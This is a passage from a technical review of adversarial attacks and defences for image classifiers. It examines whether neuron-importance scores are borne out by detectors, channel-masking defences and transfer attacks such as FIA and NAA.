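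The two results can be reconciled because Tao and colleagues counted individual adversarial examples, while Carlini counted images for which at least one example got past the detector. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would mean that the detector still rejected about 97% of attempts. Carlini's count is the relevant one for an attacker who has a copy of the system and can test examples in private. Rejecting most attempts might still be useful in a system that locks a user out after a few failures.

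Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, reran the detector and could not reproduce its original results with the published settings. For one patch attack, it caught 19% of the examples instead of 97%. They matched the published figures only by varying $\beta$ between 8 and 19 depending on the attack, which a defender doesn't know in advance. A smaller $\beta$ strengthens the witnesses more, so at $\beta = 8$ the witness in the example above would grow by 46%.

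Ma and Ye also repeated Carlini's attack. With $\beta$ at 60, the detector missed three adversarial examples, and with $\beta$ at 5 it caught all three. However, by their own counts, the detector with $\beta$ at 5 also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 inputs (92%) that the network classified correctly. A detector that flags so many inputs would catch most attacks by chance. They found that the results also varied with the operating system and the software library, although they had only a few examples for each combination.

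### What a broken defence shows about its scores

A successful attack on a defence shows that changing the chosen neurons doesn't prevent errors, but the scores may still describe those neurons correctly. Carlini's attack doesn't undermine the evidence that witness neurons respond to noses and mouths. Similarly, a new attack on Ghorbani and Zou's repaired Inception-v3 wouldn't show that they had removed the wrong 16 filters.

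The attacks also succeeded for reasons unrelated to the ranking of neurons, so both defenses might have failed even with a perfect ranking. Pruning failed because an attacker could get better gradients from the unpruned network, and the face detector failed because an attacker could keep trying.

For the same reason, a defence's success against attacks is good evidence for its scores only if the same treatment fails when applied to other neurons. Dhillon and colleagues compared their method with dropout, which switches neurons off regardless of their activation, and found that dropout gave little protection. But if their method's protection came from noisy gradients, the comparison measured how well each kind of randomness disrupted the attack.

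Tao and colleagues don't report a test with random neurons in place of the witnesses, but they did leave out the witnesses for one feature at a time. Detection mostly fell by less than five points, while false alarms rose from 9.91% to between 18% and 27%. The witnesses therefore seem to have mattered more for keeping the network's answers stable on unaltered faces than for detecting attacks.

### Learning which channels matter during training

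Another approach is to train the network with the masking in place. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, began by attacking an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with PGD and examining the last 512 channels before the logits. Even after adversarial training, roughly 150 of the channels with the lowest weights to the true class were much more active on attacked images than on benign ones. The network classified 69.0% of attacked cars correctly but only 16.7% of attacked cats. The most active channels tended to have the largest weights to the true class for cars but not for cats.

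Bai and colleagues had already proposed channel-wise activation suppressing in 2021, which trains extra modules along with the network to learn which channels to turn down. Yan and colleagues object that Bai and colleagues never showed that these are the channels that attacks over-activate.

Their alternative, importance-based feature selection, computes the importance of each channel explicitly. A small extra network, the probe, guesses the class from a layer's activations. The relevance of a channel is the gradient of the sum of the probe's $k$ highest logits with respect to that channel. A function such as the sigmoid then turns the relevance $g_i$ into a multiplier for the channel:

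$$m_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha g_i}}$$

When $\alpha$ is large, the function nearly silences channels with negative relevance and leaves those with positive relevance unchanged. Other versions of the function let the multiplier keep growing with relevance. Using the probe avoids taking gradients through the rest of the network, which would have made training unstable.

Yan and colleagues use at least two logits because the probe's first guess may be wrong. Similar classes share features, so the true class is often among the top few. In the four-neuron network, however, adding the two logits together ($k = 2$) gives h1 to h4 relevances of 1, 1, 1 and 2. The mask suppresses none of them, and a multiplier that grows with relevance would favour h4, which the attack exploits. With more classes, the mask can turn down channels that support unlikely classes, but it still can't separate the true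 class from its closest rival, which is often the class an attack pushes the image towards.

On CIFAR-10, the method raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under 100 steps of PGD by 4 percentage points. It also reduced the tendency of adversarially trained networks to become less robust late in training. The gain is larger than those from training on neuron sensitivity. However, PGD alone is a weaker test than AutoAttack, and an attacker who knows the defence could target the probe.

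*FACM* (2022) compares channel-wise suppression and importance-based selection with its own defence, which uses features from intermediate layers. On CIFAR-10, its defence was more robust than channel-wise suppression under every attack but one. Adding it to importance-based selection improved robustness to attacks that optimise the perturbation and to attacks that use only the network's outputs. Importance-based selection therefore left some room for improvement, although both comparisons come from a paper proposing a competing defence.

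These methods provide only indirect evidence about scores from benign images. Importance-based selection computes relevance on whatever image it receives, attacked or not. The network also learns its weights with the multipliers in place, so it can learn to rely on the channels they favour. A gain shows that this kind of training helps, but a ranking of channels in a network trained without it might still be wrong.

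### Keeping only the guessed class's neurons

Kulkarni and Weng test benign rankings more directly because their defence does not change the network's weights. It ranks the neurons near the output once for each class, predicts the class of each new image, and then runs the image again with only that class's top-ranked neurons.

They rank neurons in two ways. One uses leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the class's logit drops when a neuron is removed. Computing these scores for the 512 neurons in the last stage of a ResNet-18 took about 28 minutes on one graphics card. In a standard ResNet-18, only averaging and a linear layer come after this stage, so the drop equals the neuron's average activation times its weight to the class. A single pass over the images would therefore give the same ranking.

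The other ranking uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and took about 2 minutes to compute. CLIP measures how well each benign image fits the name of a class. A neuron ranks high for that class if its activations correlate strongly with these measurements across the images. Because the ranking measures only this correlation and ignores the neuron's weights to the classes, a neuron like h2 could rank near the top for A.

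The first pass adds random noise $v$ to the image $x$ and computes a probability for each class. The second pass uses these probabilities $\hat y$ to mask the activations $A(x)$ of the original image:

$$\hat y = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{f(x + v)}{\tau}\right), \qquad \text{answer} = h\left(m\hat y \cdot A(x)\right)$$

Here $f$ is the whole network and $h$ is the part after the masked layer. The table $m$ has a 1 for each of a class's top neurons and a 0 for the rest. Kulkarni and Weng set $\tau$ to 0.01, which gives nearly all the probability to one class, so the mask keeps almost only that class's top neurons. The two authors keep 50 of the 512 or 640 neurons on the two CIFAR datasets, and 750 of 2,048 on ImageNet.

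They call the noise randomized smoothing, but that technique normally averages over many noisy copies, and they use only one. This keeps the running time to about twice that of an ordinary prediction. Two of the three other test-time defences they tried took 8 and 46 times as long as an ordinary prediction.

All the networks had already been adversarially trained. Kulkarni and Weng ran nine attacks and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all nine. Three attacks targeted the defended network: AutoAttack, a version of PGD that averages gradients over 20 runs, and RayS, which uses only the predicted labels. The other six used adversarial examples made for the undefended network. Such examples had broken several earlier test-time defences in a 2022 re-evaluation by Croce and colleagues.

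The gains below are averages in percentage points, at limits of 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Networks | Accuracy under AutoAttack without the defence | Gain under AutoAttack, leave-one-out | Gain under all nine attacks, leave-one-out | Gain under all nine attacks, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 50.6% to 57.8% | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 | 27.2% to 30.7% | 4.9 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
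| ImageNet | 2 | 26.2% to 34.6% | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed, except that the CLIP ranking lowered it by about 1.5 points on ImageNet. On three of the CIFAR-10 networks, the other test-time defences changed accuracy under the nine attacks by between −0.4 and +0.5 points.

At least one of the larger gains seems to be overstated. Kulkarni and Weng report that a WideResNet with the leave-one-out ranking withstood all nine attacks on 57.88% of images, but they also report that it withstood one of those attacks on only 57.32%. The figure for all nine can't be higher than the figure for one, so if the single-attack figure is right, the gain on this network is at most 1.2 points instead of 1.76.

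They used the same network, which has 640 neurons in the masked layer, to test each part of the defence:

| Neurons kept | Noise in the first pass | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | All nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | 85.36% | 56.17% | 56.12% |
| All (one pass only) | Yes | 84.93% | 56.19% | 56.14% |
| Random 50 per class | Yes | 85.33% | 56.20% | 56.15% |
| Top 50, CLIP | No | 85.09% | 59.00% | 56.12% |
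| Top 50, CLIP | Yes | 84.98% | 60.26% | 57.46% |
| Top 50, leave-one-out | No | 85.33% | 58.59% | 56.12% |
| Top 50, leave-one-out | Yes | 85.17% | 59.61% | 57.88% |

The random masks are a valuable control that the earlier defences lacked. They gave no protection, so the choice of neurons to keep matters, at least against these attacks. But keeping a random 50 of the 640 neurons left accuracy on unaltered images almost unchanged. The layer must be highly redundant, which makes it hard to say that any particular neuron carries a correct prediction there.

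### How much depends on the first guess

Masking reinforces the first pass's guess. Suppose the top two neurons for the attacked image in the four-neuron network are h1 and h2 for A, and h3 and h4 for B. If the first guess is A, masking keeps h1 and h2, and the margin rises from −3.8 to 3.0, which gives the right answer. If the first guess is B, masking keeps h3 and h4, and the margin falls to −6.8.

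Kulkarni and Weng added the noise because they recognised this weakness. Without it, accuracy under the nine attacks exactly matched that of the undefended network, whichever ranking they used. The whole gain therefore depends on the noise turning some wrong predictions into right ones. This is plausible when the adversarial examples were made to fool the undefended network, since many of them lie just across the boundary between two classes.

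An attacker can account for the noise, though. When AutoAttack targeted the noisy network without a mask, accuracy was 56.19%, about the same as without noise. The first guess is therefore about as easy to attack as the original network. When AutoAttack targeted the full defence with the CLIP ranking, accuracy was 60.26%, but the strongest set of examples made for the undefended network reduced it to 57.53%. The direct attack was also the weaker one against stochastic activation pruning, though the gap was smaller here.

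Kulkarni and Weng argue that their defence doesn't hide gradients. The gradient-free Square Attack was less successful than AutoAttack, and accuracy fell below 1% when they raised the perturbation limit to 32/255. These checks show that the gradients are useful to an attacker, but not that an attacker can use them to change the first guess. In the four-neuron network, dividing the logits by 0.01 raises the benign margin from 4.5 to 450, where the softmax is completely flat. A gradient attack would then treat the mask as fixed, except on images very close to a boundary.

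A stronger test would be to make examples that fool the noisy first pass and then run them through the full defence, which none of the nine attacks does. If those examples also fool the full defence, most of the 1.3 to 1.5 points gained on CIFAR-10 could disappear, as the similar gain from *MeanSparse* did under a stronger attack.

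## Testing the scores by attacking the highest-scoring neurons

Neuron scores can also guide an attack. An attacker scores the neurons of one network, the source, and alters an image to weaken the neurons that support the right answer and strengthen those that oppose it. The attacker then gives the altered image to a second network, the target, which wasn't used to make it. The two networks don't share neurons, so the attack can fool the target only if the change to the image also disturbs something the target relies on. If the attack does fool the target, the scores probably reflect features that several networks share, and not just peculiarities of the source.

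The best-known attacks of this kind score the neurons before altering the image and don't update the scores afterward. They therefore also test whether scores from benign images stay useful during an attack.

### Four ways to weight the neurons

These attacks alter the image to change the activations of a layer, usually one in the middle of the source. A "neuron" here is a single value in a channel's grid, not the channel's average. The simplest attack, NRDM (2018), treats all neurons equally and makes the layer's activations on the attacked image differ as much as possible from those on the benign one. In the four-neuron network, raising h1 would increase this difference as much as lowering it would, even though raising h1 strengthens the right answer.

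Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, added a rule for whether to raise or lower each neuron's activation. They assume that a neuron supports the current prediction if it is more active than the average channel at the same position, and opposes it otherwise. The attack lowers the first group and raises the second. They acknowledge that some highly active neurons don't support the prediction, but found the rule a usable approximation. On the benign image in the four-neuron network, the average activation is 0.875, so the attack would lower h1 and h2 and raise h3 and h4. These are the right changes for h1, h3 and h4, but lowering h2 doesn't help the attack.

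Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, took the weights from gradients. Their attack, FIA, makes 30 copies of the image with random pixels missing and averages the gradient of the true class's logit over the copies. The averaging is meant to cancel gradients that depend on fine details only the source cares about. With these averages as the weights $w_n$, the attack minimises

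$$\sum_n w_n\,\varphi_n(x^{\mathrm{adv}})$$

which lowers neurons with positive weights and raises those with negative ones.

Zhang and colleagues based their neuron attribution-based attack (NAA) on conductance, which adds up gradients as the image fades in from a baseline. Their baseline is a black image $x'$, for which the network's output is close to zero, so the neurons' scores add up to roughly the output on the real image. At step $k$ of the path, let $g_k$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the neuron, and $r_k$ the rate at which the neuron's activation is changing. The exact score is the average of $g_k r_k$. Zhang and colleagues replace it with the product of the two averages:

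$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k r_k \;\approx\; \bar g\,\bar r = \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial F(x^{(k)})}{\partial \varphi_n}\right)\left(\varphi_n(x)-\varphi_n(x')\right)$$

The error is the covariance of $g_k$ and $r_k$. They assume it is zero, arguing that the gradient depends on the layers after the neuron, the rate of change depends on the layers before it, and these two parts of the network are independent. But both parts process the same half-faded image, and they were trained together. The assumption holds in the four-neuron network because the activations grow at a constant rate. It fails for a neuron that switches on only after the output has levelled off, and that neuron's score is larger than it should be.

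This error matters less to the attack than it might seem, because NAA keeps the average gradient fixed and recomputes only the activation as the image changes. The baseline's activation is therefore a constant that doesn't affect the result. In the version that Zhang and colleagues compared with other attacks, NAA minimises the same kind of weighted sum as FIA, but averages gradients over 30 faded images instead of 30 masked ones. Comparing the two attacks tests these two ways of averaging gradients, so it can't show whether neuron scores should add up to the output.

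The benign activation also has no effect in either attack. A neuron that is inactive on the benign image has a neuron influence of zero, but these attacks can still give it a large weight, as they should for h4.

### Transfer between matched networks

Zhang and colleagues compared all four attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with the same networks, layers, number of steps and perturbation budget (16/255). They used four networks in turn as the source. The table gives averages calculated from their individual success rates. The first row shows an ordinary attack on the network's output for comparison.

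| Attack | Weights of the neurons | On the source itself | On the three other ordinary networks | On five adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | None | 99.6% | 46.3% | 20.1% |
| NRDM | All equal | 89.0% | 63.9% | 20.4% |
| FDA | Sign from mean activation | 87.1% | 64.6% | 21.3% |
| FIA | Gradients over masked images | 95.4% | 78.4% | 44.2% |
| NAA | Gradients along a path | 96.5% | 81.4% | 54.8% |

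Attacking a middle layer helped on ordinary networks even without a score. Taking the sign from mean activation added less than a point on average, but the effect varied widely with the source network. It was about 17 points worse than equal weights when the source was Inception-v3, and about 13 points better when the source was a ResNet. Mean activation is therefore an unreliable guide to which neurons support a prediction, as the neuron-removal tests also suggested.

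Gradients made a much larger difference. An ablation by Wang, Guo and colleagues supports this, because it changed only the weights. They compared using no weights, weighting by the gradient on the unaltered image, and weighting by the gradient averaged over masked copies. The averaged gradient was clearly the best in every case. Of the three options, the gradient on the unaltered image is the closest to neuron influence, so the ablation only partly supports scores like those of Chen and colleagues.

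The small advantage of NAA over FIA on ordinary networks depends on the test. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reran many transfer attacks in the same setup, with ResNet-50 as the source. FIA fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, on 71.2% of images, compared with 61.6% for NAA. On a vision transformer, NAA did better, with 19.5% compared with 12.6% for FIA. The ordinary attack with no neuron weights reached 14.5% on the transformer, so FIA's weights didn't help there.

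*DANAA* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the zero-covariance assumption but replaces the straight path from a black image with one that starts at the real image and moves in the direction of an attack, with random noise added at each step. It reports success rates on adversarially trained networks 7.1% higher on average than NAA's. This could mean that gradients from partly attacked images are a better guide than gradients from benign ones, but the noise in its settings is a hundred times larger than the attack's own step, so the gain may instead come from averaging over noisy images.

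### Supporting and opposing neurons

Zhang and colleagues also varied how much weight NAA gave to neurons with negative scores. Attacks transferred best when positive and negative neurons had equal weight, and they concluded that the two groups are equally important. The result suggests that an attack should strengthen the neurons that count against the right answer as well as suppress those that support it.

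It doesn't show that the two groups do equal damage. With equal weights, the weighted sum estimates the network's output, so minimising it is a sensible way to lower the output however the damage is divided. For example, equal weights would suit the four-neuron network, even though nearly two thirds of the attack's damage there came through the opposing neurons.

They then tried functions that exaggerated either the largest or the smallest scores, but neither worked better than using the scores unchanged. Pushing every neuron in the layer in proportion to its score fooled more networks than concentrating on the highest-scoring neurons. This is what we would expect if the features that networks share are spread over many neurons, and it gives little support to the idea that a few high-scoring neurons carry the prediction.

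### Attacks on one neuron at a time

*NAT* (Nakka and Alahi, 2025) nevertheless found that an attack through a single neuron can transfer well. The paper began with an earlier attack that tries to change a whole layer of VGG16 at once. Of the layer's 512 neurons (here whole channels), that attack changed one a great deal and left 424 almost unaffected. The eight most disturbed neurons all responded to similar circular textures. An attack that gives every neuron the same weight therefore doesn't necessarily use them all.

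For each of the 512 neurons, they trained a separate generator, a network that alters images to shift that neuron's activation as far as possible in either direction. After a short training run, they kept the 40 neurons whose attacks best fooled another network, DenseNet121, and fully trained the generators for those neurons. They then tested these generators on 41 networks with a perturbation limit of 10/255. In the last column, an attack counts as successful if any of ten altered images, each made for a different neuron, fools the target network.

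| Targets | Whole layer | One neuron | Any of ten neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional networks | 71.5% | 84.0% | 93.9% |
| 7 transformers | 15.5% | 25.0% | 44.9% |
| 18 hybrid or efficient networks | 35.4% | 53.6% | 74.1% |

The attack on the whole layer used the same source network, layer and type of loss, so the comparison suggests that attacks on some neurons transfer to other networks much better than attacks on others. But Nakka and Alahi chose the neurons by how well their attacks transferred, not by an attribution score, so the high success rates don't validate any such score. A direct test would be to correlate neuron influence or conductance with the transfer rates they had for all 512 neurons after the short training run.

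In *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*, Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025) chose the neuron for their simplest attack at random rather than by score. The neuron was near the output of a network trained on ImageNet, and they looked for a single perturbation that raised its activation on many images to about ten standard deviations above its mean. They then added the perturbation to aerial photographs and ran these through networks built by retraining only the last layer or layers of the original.

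On two sets of aerial photographs, accuracy fell by an average of 63 and 70 percentage points. Random groups of neurons lowered it by 73 and 78 points, and groups of 12 neurons that shared a lot of information lowered it by 75 and 80. (The paper gives 76 instead of 75, but one of its four subtractions is wrong by five points.) Choosing neurons that share information therefore lowered accuracy by only two or three points more than choosing them at random.

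These targets shared most of their weights with the source, which makes transfer much easier. On networks of other designs, the single-neuron attack lowered accuracy by about 26 points on the first dataset. The experiment still shows why tests of neuron scores need random controls. If pushing a random neuron far enough can ruin a prediction, ruining one by pushing a high-scoring neuron is weak evidence that the neuron's score is right.

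*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (2025) selected pairs of channels to adjust an attack's gradients, and found that the attack's success hardly changed whether it used one pair or 50. The paper suggests that a few channels hold most of the important information, but the result would look the same if the choice of channels made little difference.

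### Why a better attack need not mean a better score

The optimisation method can affect transfer as much as the neuron weights do. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, adding momentum, which makes each step continue partly in the direction of earlier ones, raised success on VGG-16 from 36.5% to 57.9% with the same loss. Adding FIA's weights as well raised it another 13 points. MEF, which uses no neuron scores and looks for perturbations that still work after small changes to the image, reached 95.3% on VGG-16 and 68.4% on the transformer. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) also improved transfer by changing the optimisation, whereas running PGD for more steps reduced transfer.

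Transfer also depends on the layer attacked. NAA fooled its source network most often when it attacked deep layers, but transferred best from middle ones. Zhang and colleagues think attacks on deep layers overfit the source. *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (2025) found a similar pattern for networks that classify three-dimensional shapes, with the best transfer from the second of four convolutional layers. The best layer varies by attack. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation* (2024), which adds random noise to a layer's features, got its best results from shallow layers in seven of eight networks. Chen and colleagues score neurons near the output, so evidence from middle layers may not apply to their ranking.

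The success rate also depends on which network is the source and which is the target, even when the attack stays the same. FIA succeeded on 95.7% of images from VGG-16 to Inception-v3, and on 71.4% in the opposite direction. The two networks share the same features in both directions, so something besides shared features must also affect the success rate.

*Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (2020) gives more direct evidence from inside the target network. It measured how far an attack made each layer's features resemble those of a chosen wrong class. An attack on the output of ResNet-50 had very different effects inside ResNet-50 and the target, DenseNet-121. An attack on an intermediate layer strongly disturbed the intermediate layers of both. Attacks can therefore reach features that the two networks share, although this measurement covers whole layers and doesn't identify individual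 neurons.

It is also unclear whether the weights in FIA and NAA identify the right channels or only the right positions. Each position in a channel's grid has its own weight, and Wang, Guo and colleagues show that averaging the gradients concentrates the weights on the object in the picture. An attack might transfer better just because it targets the object's location. Giving each channel the same weight at every position, or shuffling the weights among channels while keeping their positions, would distinguish the two explanations.

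An attack might transfer badly even if its scores described the source network perfectly. A network's correct prediction can depend partly on a texture that other networks don't use. The neurons that detect this texture carry the prediction in that network, so a defender needs to know about them, but an attack through them would fail on the other networks. FIA averages gradients to suppress such neurons. Zhang and colleagues argue that their independence assumption improves transfer, because an attack that took account of the links between earlier and later layers would overfit the source. If they are right, scores that describe the source network less accurately can produce attacks that transfer better.
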